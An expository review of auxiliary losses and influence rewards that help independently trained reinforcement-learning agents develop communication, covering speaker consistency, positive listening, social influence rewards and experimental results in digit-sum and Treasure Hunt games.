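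Messages can also carry no information about the speaker's action and still be informative about what the speaker observes. This happens if the speaker always pulls the lever left, because its action never varies. It also happens if the speaker sees two independent coins, reports the first and pulls the lever according to the second. Lowe and colleagues likewise say that speaker consistency is sufficient but not necessary for positive signalling, because a message may describe earlier observations.

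The inequality fails if the message itself affects the speaker's action. In *AI Mother Tongue* (2025), each agent produces a sequence of symbols, and the first symbol determines whether it cooperates or defects. If an agent picked that symbol at random, its message would determine its action but carry no information about its situation. A weaker version of this problem arises in the matrix games of Lowe and colleagues, where agents see all the messages of a round, including their own, before they act. Two agents could in principle coordinate by treating random messages as a public coin toss. Lowe and colleagues ruled this out for their agents by showing that the agents' learned messages scored higher than random ones.

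### Training on consistency

No one appears to have trained a speaker directly on how much information its messages carry about its own next action. Jaques and colleagues introduced speaker consistency only to analyze agents, and found it higher in agents trained with a social influence reward than in baseline agents.

Two other papers support the general idea of training the speaker for consistency, although neither tests the loss of Eccles and colleagues. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, made speakers more consistent early in training by using the structure of a learned representation space, without a mutual information term. They report that this did substantially better than policy gradients in a game played from raw pixels, where policy gradients alone failed. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020)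 adds a different signalling loss, also meant to make the speaker's messages consistent. In a simple classification game, its baseline models could not find a useful protocol without that loss.

Other papers reward mutual information between different variables. *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) rewards mutual information between the message and the concept the speaker has to convey, and between the message and the listener's action. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards mutual information between the sender's actions and the receiver's observations. Its agents have no ready-made channel and must first find out which of their actions can reach the other agent. The paper combines the reward with a separate loss because the reward alone does not maximise the information.

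The trajectory is preferable to the action as a training signal because a speaker trained on the action can raise its consistency by changing its behaviour instead of its messages. For example, it could pull the lever in step with the symbols it sends, even if the task calls for something else. The action version might still suit games in which the listener mainly needs to know the speaker's next move. It would do nothing in the original coin game, because the speaker has no move to announce.

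### Continuous messages that repel one another

The formulas so far assume a small set of symbols. Villanger and Bojesen extended the speaker's loss to messages made of real numbers. Each component of a message lies between −1 and 1, and they joined the two ends of this range to form a circle. A message with n components is then a point on an n-dimensional torus, a surface without edges.

Instead of calculating entropies, they make the messages in a batch push one another apart. The distance between two messages is

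d(m, m′) = √Σ min(|mᵢ − m′ᵢ|, 2 − |mᵢ − m′ᵢ|)²,

which takes the shorter way around the circle for each component i. Each pair then adds a penalty

ℓ(m, m′) = max(λ₂ − λ₁d(m, m′), 0),

and the loss is the average penalty over all pairs in the batch. The penalty falls steadily with distance and disappears when the messages are λ₂/λ₁ apart. In their game Sequence Guess, λ₁ was 100 and λ₂ was 10, so the cutoff was 0.1. With one component, messages at 0.95 and −0.97 are only 0.08 apart around the circle and incur a penalty of 2, while messages at 0.3 and 0.5 incur none. The cutoff leaves the speaker free to arrange its messages as the task requires once they are far enough apart to tell apart.

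The speaker's loss corresponds to the entropy of the average message, the part of the objective that spreads messages out. It has no term corresponding to the target entropy. The speaker's network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each component of the message, and the standard deviation controls how random that component is.

Only the sample code shows that the repulsion applies to the means, not to the sent messages. If it applied to the sent messages, a speaker could satisfy it by adding noise, just as random symbols satisfy the first term of the discrete loss. A speaker can separate its means only by responding differently to different inputs. The code also exempts pairs with identical means, which makes sense when the same situation occurs twice in a batch.

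Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation with batches of 2,048, so Villanger and Bojesen suggest splitting the batch in half and comparing only across the halves, which takes less computation but is noisier. They still consider repulsion easier and more robust than estimating entropies from batches of discrete messages.

### Thirty runs of two games

They tested the losses on both games. In Sequence Guess, the hidden sequence has three letters from a three-letter alphabet. The agent that knows it, the "mastermind", sends the guesser a message after each guess, and every extra turn carries a penalty of 0.1. In Negotiation, the agents take turns proposing a division of three kinds of goods and sending a message. Neither sees the other's proposals, so the messages have to convey them. If the agents agree, both receive the combined value of the division relative to the best possible one.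 If they don't agree within six turns, both receive −1.

For each game they trained the speaker's messages on the task reward alone, on the signalling loss alone, or on both. The agents always learned their other actions from the task reward. They also ran the continuous games with and without gradients passing between the agents. The figures below are average returns over 30 runs with 95% confidence intervals, on a scale where the best possible expected return is 1.

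| Game and messages | Gradients between agents | Reward alone | Signalling loss alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence Guess, discrete | No | 0.693 ± 0.020 | 0.551 ± 0.014 | 0.782 ± 0.035 |
| Sequence Guess, continuous | No | 0.778 ± 0.029 | 0.803 ± 0.011 | 0.897 ± 0.024 |
| Sequence Guess, continuous | Yes | 0.780 ± 0.034 | 0.958 ± 0.010 | 0.921 ± 0.020 |
| Negotiation, continuous | No | 0.951 ± 0.008 | 0.987 ± 0.002 | 0.986 ± 0.003 |
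| Negotiation, continuous | Yes | 0.942 ± 0.009 | 0.976 ± 0.010 | 0.979 ± 0.008 |

Adding the signalling loss to the reward improved the result in every row. But the figures come from the best batch of each run, so they show the agents' peak performance rather than their performance at the end of training. This matters most in Negotiation, where learning was unstable and the messages helped only intermittently. Negotiation is also a weaker test of independent learners, because its agents trained with a centralised baseline, a shared estimate of the expected return. Agents can reach about 0.92 there without any messages, so messages can add at most about 0.08.

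Discrete Sequence Guess is the closest to the setting of Eccles and colleagues. Agents that learned only from reward reached 0.693, far above the 0.11 available without messages, so they could start communicating without the loss, but the loss helped them communicate better. Villanger and Bojesen suggest that learning from reward alone may stall when a speaker sends the same message in two different states, because most attempts to distinguish the states make performance worse at first, and the agents return to their old policy. A loss that favours using every message discourages the speaker from giving different states the same message.

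With the signalling loss alone, the discrete pair reached 0.551, about halfway to perfect play. The mastermind in those runs learned only to vary its messages between situations. It did not learn from the reward which messages were useful, so the guesser had to work out what they meant. This result is good evidence that one agent can learn to use a signal that was not designed for it.

It is harder to explain why the result was not better. Villanger and Bojesen argue that the signalling loss can suffice when all the information fits into one message, and that otherwise the reward is needed to decide what to leave out. They use this to explain why the signalling loss did best on its own in the continuous game with gradients. But a discrete message in Sequence Guess has three symbols from an alphabet of three, so there are 27 possible messages for 27 possible sequences. All the information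 fits into one message, yet removing the reward lowered the score from 0.782 to 0.551.

The target entropy may be partly responsible, because training on the loss alone does not stop a speaker from sending some symbols at random. Another problem arises if messages have several symbols and an implementation calculates the loss for each symbol separately. A speaker can then satisfy the loss by repeating one informative symbol, so a three-symbol message conveys only a third of the information it could carry.

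## The listener's loss: actions that depend on messages

The positive listening loss rewards the listener for acting differently than it would without messages. The listener can calculate this loss using only its own network and the messages it has received. But messages arrive throughout training, so the listener has no record of how it acts without them.

### Two passes through one network

To fill this gap, Eccles and colleagues train a *no-message policy*, an estimate of how the listener would act if its messages were removed. The calculation has four steps:

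1. The listener plays an episode as usual. At each step its network outputs a probability for every action, π(a|x), where x is everything the listener has observed, done and received so far.
2. The algorithm runs the same network through the same episode again, with the same observations and actions but with zeros in place of every message. The network builds a separate memory during this pass. Its output is the no-message policy, π₀(a|x′), where x′ is the trajectory without the messages.
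3. Training adjusts the no-message policy to predict the real one, by minimising the cross-entropy L_ce = −Σ π(a|x) ln π₀(a|x′).
4. Training adjusts the real policy to move away from the no-message policy, by minimising L_pl = −Σ |π(a|x) − π₀(a|x′)|. The sum is the *L1 distance* between the two distributions, and the minus sign means that a larger distance gives a lower loss.

The cross-entropy in step 3 is lowest, on average, when the no-message policy equals the listener's average policy across the messages it receives in that situation. If the listener in the coin game guesses heads 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B, and the two symbols are equally common, its no-message policy should be 50/50. If A arrives three times in four, it should be 70/30 in favor of heads.

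Step 3 trains the network's output for zeroed messages, which would otherwise be arbitrary. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to changes in their inputs, so setting messages to zero may disrupt an agent even if the messages carried no useful information. Suppose a listener guesses heads after both A and B, but tails when the input is zeros. It makes no distinction between the symbols, yet the distance in step 4 is 2, the largest possible. It also satisfies Lowe and colleagues' definition of positive listening, which compares the response to a message with the response to zeros. Step 3 trains the network to guess heads on zeros too, which reduces the distance to zero. In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues got worse results when they gave the cross-entropy no weight, but the choice among weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 made no significant difference.

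The no-message policy also needs access to everything else the listener observes. A listener in the digit task acts differently when it sees a 3 than when it sees an 8, whatever the message. If the algorithm compared the listener's policy with an average over all rounds, this difference would count as listening. Belikov (2026) similarly warns in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding an agent for control over its own future can produce a degenerate solution if the calculation leaves out the current state.

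### Where the gradients stop

The cross-entropy and the distance each depend on both policies, but each should change only one. The algorithm therefore holds the real policy constant when computing the gradient of the cross-entropy, and the no-message policy constant when computing the gradient of the distance.

Without the block on the cross-entropy gradient, the listener could learn to ignore its messages because that would make its behaviour easier to predict, but the loss is meant to make its actions depend on them.

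Without the block on the distance, the listener could increase the distance by making the no-message policy wrong. If a listener guesses heads half the time whatever it hears, its true no-message policy is 50/50 and the distance should be zero. Moving the no-message policy to 100/0 raises the distance to 1.0, more than the 0.8 of a listener that follows each symbol 90% of the time. The cross-entropy would only weakly counteract this at the weights used in the digit task, 0.01 for the distance and 0.001 for the cross-entropy. If the listener kept guessing at random, its no-message policy would settle at about 98/2, with a distance of 0.95.

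The separation is incomplete because both passes use the same weights, so a change that improves the no-message prediction also shifts the real policy slightly. The prediction can also lag behind the real policy. If the listener starts guessing heads more often after both symbols, and the no-message policy is slow to follow, the loss rewards the change as though it were listening. The lag probably mattered little in the digit task, because the weight of the cross-entropy had little effect on the results there.

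As with the speaker's loss, the paper's pseudocode omits minus signs that appear in its equations. Minimising the two quantities as written in the pseudocode would train the listener to ignore its messages.

### From entropy to distance

The distance replaces a measure that Eccles and colleagues took from earlier work, the causal influence of communication (CIC). Their version for several time steps is

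CIC(x) = H(a|x′) − H(a|x),

the listener's uncertainty about its next action without any of the messages, minus its uncertainty with them. They set this equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(π‖π₀), but the two are equal only on average over messages.

Suppose again that A arrives three times in four, so the no-message policy is 70/30. The listener's choice has an entropy of 0.325 nats after either symbol, compared with 0.611 for the no-message policy, so the difference is always 0.286. The divergence is 0.116 after A and 0.794 after B, because the rarer symbol moves the listener further from the no-message policy. The average divergence, weighted by how often each symbol occurs, is also 0.286.

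For a single message, the entropy difference can be negative. If a listener almost always guesses heads, and a rare message makes it choose at random, the message has influenced the listener but made it less certain. The divergence is never negative, so it is a better measure of a single message's effect.

For training, however, Eccles and colleagues used the L1 distance, which they found more stable in practice. They don't explain why, but the coin game suggests a reason. If the listener follows each symbol with probability ½ + d and the no-message policy is 50/50, the L1 distance is 2d for positive d, so its gradient is 2 however weakly the listener responds. The divergence is about 2d² when d is small, so its gradient is about 4d, which is close to zero when the listener barely responds. At d = 0.01, the divergence's gradient is about a fiftieth of the L1 distance's.

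The other reason applies to a listener that responds almost deterministically. The gradient of the divergence with respect to d is ln((½ + d)/(½ − d)), which grows without limit as d approaches ½. The auxiliary objective can then prevent the task reward from correcting poor behaviour, as it can when training directly maximises the speaker's mutual information. The L1 distance has a constant gradient, so a moderate difference in reward can overcome it.

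### The coin game under the loss

Take the version of the coin game without a pass, where a right guess earns 1 point, and let the speaker be truthful. The table compares five listeners (the policies give the probabilities of guessing heads and tails, in per cent):

| Listener | Policy after A | Policy after B | L1 distance | KL divergence | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the message and guesses at random | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
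| Always guesses heads | 100/0 | 100/0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Usually follows the message | 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| Usually reads it backwards | 10/90 | 90/10 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| Always follows the message | 100/0 | 0/100 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.0 |

The loss is the same for a listener that follows the message and one that does the opposite, although their task rewards are 0.9 and 0.1. Training on this loss widens any gap already present in the untrained network, so which listener develops depends on the direction of that initial gap.

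The speaker can adapt to a backwards listener by adopting the reversed code, but the listener may also switch to following the message. If the speaker is truthful with probability ½ + e, the task reward pushes the listener towards following the message at a rate of 2e, while a loss with weight w pushes it the other way at a rate of 2w. With the digit task's weight of 0.01, the task reward is stronger when the speaker is truthful more than 51% of the time.

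The listener's loss works only if the speaker uses more than one symbol. If the speaker always sends A, the no-message policy comes to match the response to A, and the distance is zero regardless of how the listener would have responded to B. If A arrives three times in four, the listener that follows each symbol 90% of the time has an average distance of 0.6, compared with 0.8 when A and B are equally frequent. The messages don't have to mean anything, because the distance is just as large when the speaker chooses symbols at random. An entropy bonus on messages makes it harder for the speaker to start communicating, but it can therefore help the listener's loss by keeping every symbol in use.

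Eccles and colleagues consider this loss riskier than the speaker's, because most ways of making actions depend on messages are "actively unhelpful to the task", especially before the speaker has a good protocol. They kept its weight small. In the digit task they tried four weights between 0.01 and 0.3 and chose the lowest, and in Treasure Hunt they used 0.003. (A small weight may still have a large effect in Treasure Hunt, where the listener makes 500 decisions in an episode.)

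### All the messages or only the latest

Lowe and colleagues and Jaques and colleagues measured the effect of one message on the listener's next action. Eccles and colleagues' loss instead compares the listener's policy with the one it would follow if it had received no messages during the episode. To test how much this difference matters, they also trained listeners with a version that removed only the latest message. This version did no better than a baseline without a listening loss, whether or not they also used the speaker's loss. The digit task has only one message per round, so this comparison must come from Treasure Hunt, in which one agent finds treasure and another has to walk to it.

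They offer no explanation, but the listener's memory could account for the result. Suppose the speaker in the coin game reports each coin twice, sending A and A for heads or B and B for tails, and the listener guesses only after the second message, following the report 90% of the time. If the algorithm removes only the second message, the listener still remembers the first, so the no-message policy is also 90/10 after heads. The distance is then zero, even though the guess depends entirely on the messages. Removing both messages gives a no-message policy of 50/50 and a distance of 0.8. Speakers in Treasure Hunt can also repeat themselves, and in one run that Eccles and colleagues analysed, the speaker reported on the same tunnel for the rest of the episode.

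This explanation works less well early in training, when successive messages are still nearly random and the previous symbol barely predicts the next. At that stage the single-message loss does reward the listener for responding, but for responding differently to each new symbol. In a maze, a listener that changes direction with every symbol makes no progress, so the speaker would learn little from influencing it. The paper doesn't report the measurements needed to distinguish these two explanations.

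Lowe and colleagues had also proposed extending CIC over time, by changing one message and measuring how the behaviour of nearby agents changed over the following steps. They suggested using a small sample of possible messages to keep the computation manageable. Eccles and colleagues instead remove all earlier messages and look at one action. When summed over an episode, their loss can still reward an action that comes long after the message that prompted it.

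The positive listening loss misses some of a message's delayed influence, because the no-message policy still has access to the listener's past actions and observations. For example, once a message has sent the listener into a right-hand tunnel, the no-message policy can predict the listener's next step from its position. The loss therefore rewards the listener more for turning into the tunnel than for continuing along it.

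### Information or commands

*Emergent Communication with World Models* objects that auxiliary losses like this one, which press a listener to change its short-term behaviour, may turn messages into "merely commands". People seldom act at once on the information they take in, and a good listener might store a message for later or decide that it doesn't matter.

The paper's alternative is a listener that learns to predict its own future observations from messages and then chooses actions based on those predictions. Ideally, it would act on a reliable report of an object as if it had seen the object itself. The authors tested this design in a small maze with two paths, where the speaker could see which path contained a flag and the listener had time to search only one. Without communication, the listener could succeed at most half the time. Listeners learned to exceed that rate, and their networks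 became more sensitive to messages as they did so. Performance dropped sharply when the flag was further away.

The objection applies most directly to losses that measure only the immediate effect of the latest message. The version that removes all messages allows the listener to wait but doesn't reward waiting, even when waiting is right. If a listener hears about the coin on the first step and guesses on the tenth, the loss rewards it only for the guess, and it could get more reward by also making pointless movements that depend on the message during the eight steps between. Giving the loss a small weight keeps this incentive weak. When two agents share a reward, commands may be all they need, so the objection matters more to researchers who want a language that carries over to new tasks.

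### Paying the speaker for influence

Jaques and colleagues introduced the *social influence reward*, which gives a similar quantity to the speaker. An agent receives this reward for changing what other agents do, in addition to its task reward.

For messages, the calculation starts with the symbol that agent k sent on the previous step and the action probabilities of another agent, j, given that symbol. The algorithm then substitutes other symbols that k could have sent, keeping everything else that j observes and remembers the same, and averages j's action probabilities over these alternatives. The influence of k on j is the divergence between what j does given the actual message and this average. Adding up the influence on every other agent gives

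c = Σ D(p(a_j|m_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j|s_j)), summed over j,

where s_j is j's situation. Training then adjusts k's message policy to maximise αe + βc, where e is k's reward from the task and α and β are weights. In expectation, the influence on each agent is the mutual information between k's message and that agent's next action.

The influence reward requires much more information than the listener's loss, which can be calculated without access to another agent or a model of one. To calculate the reward exactly, the speaker needs the listener's policy, observations and memory, because it has to know how the listener would have responded to other messages. Jaques and colleagues gave their communicating agents this access during training. In a separate experiment, each agent instead learned a model that predicted the others' next actions from what it could see. The researchers tested this model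 only on influence through actions, not messages, and rewarded influence only over agents in view, where the predictions were more accurate.

They used two games with five agents, each of which earns points for the apples it collects. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if agents spend time cleaning a river. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly when few remain nearby, so greedy agents can destroy their own supply. The agents' rewards therefore conflict, unlike those in the experiments of Eccles and colleagues. The final scores below are totals over all agents:

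| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, with access to others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through actions, with a learned model | 392 | 588 |
| Inequity aversion, an earlier method in which agents see one another's rewards | 275 | 750 |

Agents trained to influence others through messages scored nearly twice as much as the basic agents in both games. But the basic agents had no message channel, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the influence reward. A fairer comparison is with agents that had a channel but learned their messages from the task reward alone. The influence agents learned faster than those agents and scored significantly more for most of training. In *Cleanup*, the best setting trained the messages on the influence reward alone.

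Influence through actions can also produce a kind of communication. In one *Cleanup* run, the agent with the influence reward moved only when going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. In a simpler test, one agent could release another from a box but earned no task reward for doing so. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, because a free agent has more behaviour to influence.

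Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions can be uncooperative, but argue that influence through messages is safer. The listener learns its actions only from its own task reward and can ignore the channel, so it should respond only to messages that help it. They found some support for this in a sample of 100 training conditions, where agents that were influenced more by others' messages also received more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. This doesn't establish that the messages caused the higher reward, because the conditions differed in their settings and random seeds, and better training could have increased both influence and reward.

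Jaques and colleagues also found that influence was rare, exceeding its own average on fewer than 10% of time steps. They suggest that listeners responded only when a message was useful to them. A loss that rewards the listener for responding on every step does not allow for this selectivity, which Jaques and colleagues rely on as a safeguard. Losing it matters little while the agents share a reward, but it could make a listener easier to exploit if they don't.

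### The most influential message

Eccles and colleagues found no gain from the social influence reward in their own games. They suggest that it failed in the digit task because, if the listener stays fixed, the speaker policy that maximises influence is unrelated to what the speaker sees. Influence depends on how the listener responds to each symbol, and a speaker can produce those responses without reporting anything it sees.

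If the listener's policy in the coin game stays at 90/10 after A and 10/90 after B, a truthful speaker sends the two symbols equally often, so the listener's average policy is 50/50 and each message has an influence of 0.368 nats. A speaker that ignores the coin and picks symbols at random, with equal probability, earns the same 0.368 nats. The listener is right 90% of the time with the truthful speaker but only half the time with the random one. The influence reward is calculated without reference to the coin, so it doesn't favor truthful messages over random ones.

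The result depends on how the algorithm averages over alternative messages. Jaques and colleagues' formula weights them by how likely they are given the listener's situation, which is why the truthful and random speakers tie. Lowe and colleagues' procedure for CIC weights them by the speaker's probabilities given what the speaker has just seen. A perfectly truthful speaker that sees heads never sends B, so the average is the listener's response to A, and the measured influence is zero. The random speaker still scores 0.368, so using this version as a reward would favour random messages over a reliable code.

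The argument is weaker if the listener keeps learning. A listener that loses points by responding to random messages will learn to ignore them, and the speaker then has to send useful information to regain its influence. But this only happens if responding lowers the listener's reward. When the listener has to guess the coin and the messages are random, it is right half the time whether or not it responds to them. The task reward therefore gives it no reason to stop responding, and the speaker keeps its influence without informing anyone. *Cleanup* and *Harvest* may be different because an agent that goes the wrong way loses time for collecting apples. This could partly explain why the reward worked for Jaques and colleagues, although their games differ from the digit task in many other ways.

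*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the social influence reward as rewarding an agent for affecting others' actions, whether or not this benefits the agent or those it influences. The agents in this paper instead try to maximise control over their own future states, and treat other agents as interference rather than as targets of influence.

### Influence in instruction-following and social deduction

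In *Infinite use of finite means*, Hazra, Dixit and Sen (2020) adapted the influence reward to agents that follow instructions. The speaker receives an instruction such as "push a red circle" and sends a few symbols at the start of the episode. The listener, which sees a small grid of objects but not the instruction, has to carry it out. At every step, the algorithm samples ten alternative messages from the speaker, averages the listener's action probabilities over them, and measures how far the actual message shifts those probabilities from the average. It adds this measure, an estimate of the mutual information between message and action, to the task reward with a weight of 0.01.

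Since the speaker sends its messages only once, the main danger is that the listener ignores them for the whole episode, rather than only at moments when they are irrelevant. Hazra and colleagues therefore combined the influence reward with a second reward, given when a separate network could recover the instruction from the messages, so random messages no longer score well. With both rewards, the agents completed 80.2% of instructions to walk to a red square, a target that never appeared in training, compared with 73.4% without the rewards. On instructions to pull an object twice, which were also new to them, they completed 69.8% with the rewards and 65.3% without.

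These results don't show how much the influence reward contributed, because the comparison added or removed both rewards together. The agents also weren't independent learners, since gradients passed between them. When Hazra and colleagues removed the task reward and trained on the other two alone, the messages still developed some regular structure, but the agents became significantly worse at carrying out instructions.

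A more recent version specifies which way the influence should go. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trains language models to play games such as *Werewolf*, in which a few players secretly belong to the wolves' side and the others try to identify and exile them. The system records the intended target of each public message and rewards the speaker if the other players' later votes or accusations move towards the intended outcome. Random messages would be a poor strategy, because changing a vote earns no reward unless it changes in the intended direction. That direction need not be towards the truth, since a player on the wolves' side earns the reward by turning suspicion on innocent players.

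## What the two losses did in the first experiments

Eccles and colleagues tested the losses on two tasks. In the first, each round lasts one step, which let them calculate how much each agent could gain from the channel at any point in training. In the second, two agents walk through a maze for hundreds of steps, and the speaker has to find useful information before it can report it.

### Adding two digits

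In each round of the first task, the speaker and the listener each see a separate image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener then picks one of the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. Both earn 1 point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. The agents learn separately with REINFORCE, using an image-recognition network that Eccles and colleagues took from an existing digit classifier and did not tune.

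A listener that ignores the message still knows its own digit, so ten sums remain about equally likely and it is right one time in ten. If the speaker's symbols sort the digits into k groups, the best listener is right k times in ten. The sizes of the groups don't matter, because a group of n digits comes up n times in ten and a guess within it is right one time in n. Eccles and colleagues call a run good if its final average reward is above 0.2. A speaker that only separates low digits from high ones does not meet this threshold, since even the best listener is then right only two times in ten.

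| Setting | Good runs out of 50 | Share of good runs (95% interval) | Final reward in good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 0 | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | none |
| Social influence reward | 0 | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | none |
| Listener's loss | 44 | 0.88 (0.76–0.94) | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| Speaker's loss | 49 | 0.98 (0.90–1.00) | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| Both losses | 50 | 1.00 (0.93–1.00) | 0.98 ± 0.01 |

Either loss alone takes the agents from never communicating to nearly always communicating. The speaker's loss may be more reliable than the listener's, but chance alone would produce a gap of at least five runs about one time in nine. The difference in final reward is clearer. A reward of 0.92 is about what a pair would earn if two of the ten digits shared a symbol, which the speaker's loss discourages and the listener's loss does not.

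The speaker's loss alone cannot explain the accuracy of 0.99. With 20 symbols and a target entropy of 1.0 nats, a speaker that met the target exactly could convey at most 2.0 nats per message, but identifying one of ten digits takes 2.3. Its listener could be right at most about 95% of the time. Reaching 99% requires the entropy of the speaker's choices to be about 0.77 nats or lower. The task reward must therefore have moved the speakers below the target, which was easy because missing it by 0.23 adds only about 0.005 to the weighted loss. Eccles and colleagues intended the loss and the reward to have these separate roles.

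### Which agent learns first

The success rates don't establish that the losses work for the reason Eccles and colleagues gave, which is that a loss on one agent gives the other agent something to learn from. To test this, they tracked each agent's potential gain from the channel during training, which they calculated from the rewards that four pairs would earn:

1. the current speaker with the best possible listener;
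2. the best possible listener without a channel;
3. the current listener with the best possible speaker;
4. the current listener with a speaker that picks symbols at random.

The listener's potential gain is the first reward minus the second, and the speaker's is the third minus the fourth. The best possible agents work from the digits' labels instead of the images, so they make no recognition errors that could affect the result.

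An agent's potential gain reflects the behaviour of its partner, which stays in place. The listener's potential gain depends on how much useful information the current speaker sends, and the speaker's potential gain depends on how usefully the current listener responds.

Without either loss, both measures stayed low throughout training, and the reward stayed at 0.1. With the listener's loss, the speaker's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed. With the speaker's loss, the order was reversed. Eccles and colleagues conclude that each loss strengthens the learning signal for the other agent. (In the case of the speaker's loss, their text names the speaker as the agent that benefits, but the argument requires the listener.)

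The definitions explain part of this order. The speaker's loss changes the speaker, and the listener's potential gain measures the speaker, so this measure unsurprisingly moves first. It could still have stayed flat, because a speaker could satisfy its loss by reporting the thickness of the pen stroke. Similarly, a listener could satisfy its own loss by naming a fixed sum for each symbol while ignoring its own digit. Those answers would be right at most one time in ten, so even the best speaker would gain less than 0.1 with such a listener.

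The later rise is better evidence because the speaker's loss does not train the listener's network, so when the listener begins to respond usefully, it must have learned to do so from the task reward. The same holds for the speaker when only the listener has a loss. A stricter test would be to switch the loss off once both measures had risen and check whether the protocol persists, but the paper reports no such run.

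### Two agents and a buried treasure

The second task, *Treasure Hunt*, takes place on a grid 24 squares wide and 18 high. One tunnel runs along the top and another along the bottom. Four vertical tunnels lead down from the top tunnel and stop just short of the bottom one, and a treasure lies at the end of one of the four. The listener, called the collector, starts in the top tunnel and can walk down to the treasure. The speaker, called the finder, starts in the bottom tunnel and cannot reach the treasure, but it can see the end of a vertical tunnel through the wall when it passes underneath.

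Each agent sees only the five-by-five square around itself. The vertical tunnels are far enough apart that the collector cannot see into one from another. When the collector reaches the treasure, both agents earn 1 point, and the treasure reappears at the end of a randomly chosen tunnel. An episode lasts 500 steps. At every step, each agent moves one square or stays put, and sends one of five symbols. The agents keep their roles throughout training. They learn with an *actor-critic* method, a form of policy gradient in which an agent also learns to estimate its future reward. Their networks have memory.

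On this map, a collector that picks the wrong tunnel walks 11 steps down before it can see that the end is empty, then 11 steps back. Even a collector that always knew where the treasure was would need about 35 steps to get from the end of one tunnel to the end of another. The treasure reappears in the same tunnel a quarter of the time, so such a collector could pick up about 19 treasures in an episode.

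Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents with no channel to find out what they could achieve without messages. The best pair finished with a reward of 13, and a run with a channel counts as good only if its final reward is higher.

| Setting | Good runs out of 50 | Share of good runs (95% interval) | Final reward in good runs | Final reward in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 14 | 0.28 (0.18–0.42) | 14.67 ± 0.29 | 12.45 ± 0.48 |
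| Listener's loss | 32 | 0.64 (0.50–0.76) | 14.95 ± 0.20 | 13.94 ± 0.44 |
| Speaker's loss | 42 | 0.84 (0.71–0.92) | 14.69 ± 0.18 | 14.22 ± 0.36 |
| Both losses | 47 | 0.94 (0.84–0.98) | 15.41 ± 0.14 | 15.14 ± 0.33 |

Villanger and Bojesen call communication meaningful if it raises the expected return above that of agents without a channel, but their threshold in *Treasure Hunt* is stricter, because a run has to beat the highest-scoring of 50 pairs without a channel. The averages in the table imply that the runs that missed this threshold without either loss earned about 11.6. Messages that raised a pair's reward from 11.6 to 12.8 would not be counted, so the shares in the table probably underestimate how often agents used the channel at all.

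The losses affected how often agents learned to communicate much more than how well they communicated. Adding both losses more than tripled the share of good runs but raised the average reward within those runs by only 0.74, or 5%. The average over all runs rose by 2.69. About three quarters of that increase came from having more good runs, and the rest from better protocols within them.

Comparing only the good runs probably understates how much the losses improved the quality of the protocols. The 14 good runs without a loss are those in which learning happened to go well. The speaker's loss produced 42 good runs, which must include many that would otherwise have failed. If those additional runs tend to be weaker, they lower the average, so the nearly equal averages of 14.67 and 14.69 don't show that the speaker's loss leaves quality unchanged.

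Even the best group falls well short of the 19 treasures that a fully informed collector could reach. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because the finder needs time to locate each new treasure. Much of the rest comes from the learned protocols.

### What the symbols came to mean

Eccles and colleagues examined two of the pairs trained with both losses, the one with the median final reward and the one with the highest. They recorded 100 episodes of each, and noted at every step which symbol the finder sent, where the treasure was and how the collector moved. These are the figures for the median pair, with the tunnels numbered from left to right:

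| Symbol | Treasure in tunnel 1 | Tunnel 2 | Tunnel 3 | Tunnel 4 | Collector's most common moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 8% | 35% | 46% | right 46%, down 34% |
| 1 | 36% | 35% | 22% | 7% | down 49%, left 26% |
| 2 | 6% | 5% | 14% | 75% | up 48%, right 32% |
| 3 | 32% | 35% | 24% | 9% | up 78% |
| 4 | 27% | 28% | 24% | 20% | down 73%, up 14% |

The finder in this pair walks to tunnel 4, the rightmost, and spends the rest of the episode reporting whether the treasure is there. Symbol 2 means roughly "yes". When the finder sends it, the treasure is in tunnel 4 about 75% of the time, and the collector tends to climb out of its current tunnel and head right. Symbols 1 and 3 both mean roughly "no", and the collector can't work out from either one which of the other three tunnels to try.

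But the collector moves very differently after these two symbols, so the treasure's location cannot be the only difference between them. The finder, which can see the collector at the end of the tunnel above it, may send 3 just after the collector has emptied that tunnel and has to climb out. Correlations cannot show whether this is right, because the symbol and the movement may both depend on the stage of the hunt.

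In the highest-scoring pair, no single symbol is as reliable. Symbols 0 and 2 indicate the right-hand side, with the treasure in tunnel 4 in 48% and 44% of cases respectively. Symbol 3 indicates the left, with the treasure in tunnel 1 in 56% of cases. This finder seems to report on several tunnels. Its vaguer messages about the whole map evidently helped the collector more than precise messages about one tunnel.

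After 100 steps, Eccles and colleagues replaced all the finder's messages with one constant symbol, the one most strongly linked to a particular tunnel, to show that the symbols cause the collector's movements. They timed how long the collector took to come within three squares of that tunnel's end. At that distance it cannot yet see whether the treasure is there, so the sight of treasure could not have drawn it in.

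| Pair | Steps to arrive, normal messages | Steps to arrive, constant symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100.6 ± 14.7 | 36.1 ± 3.3 |
| Highest-scoring | 85.4 ± 14.1 | 41.3 ± 7.9 |

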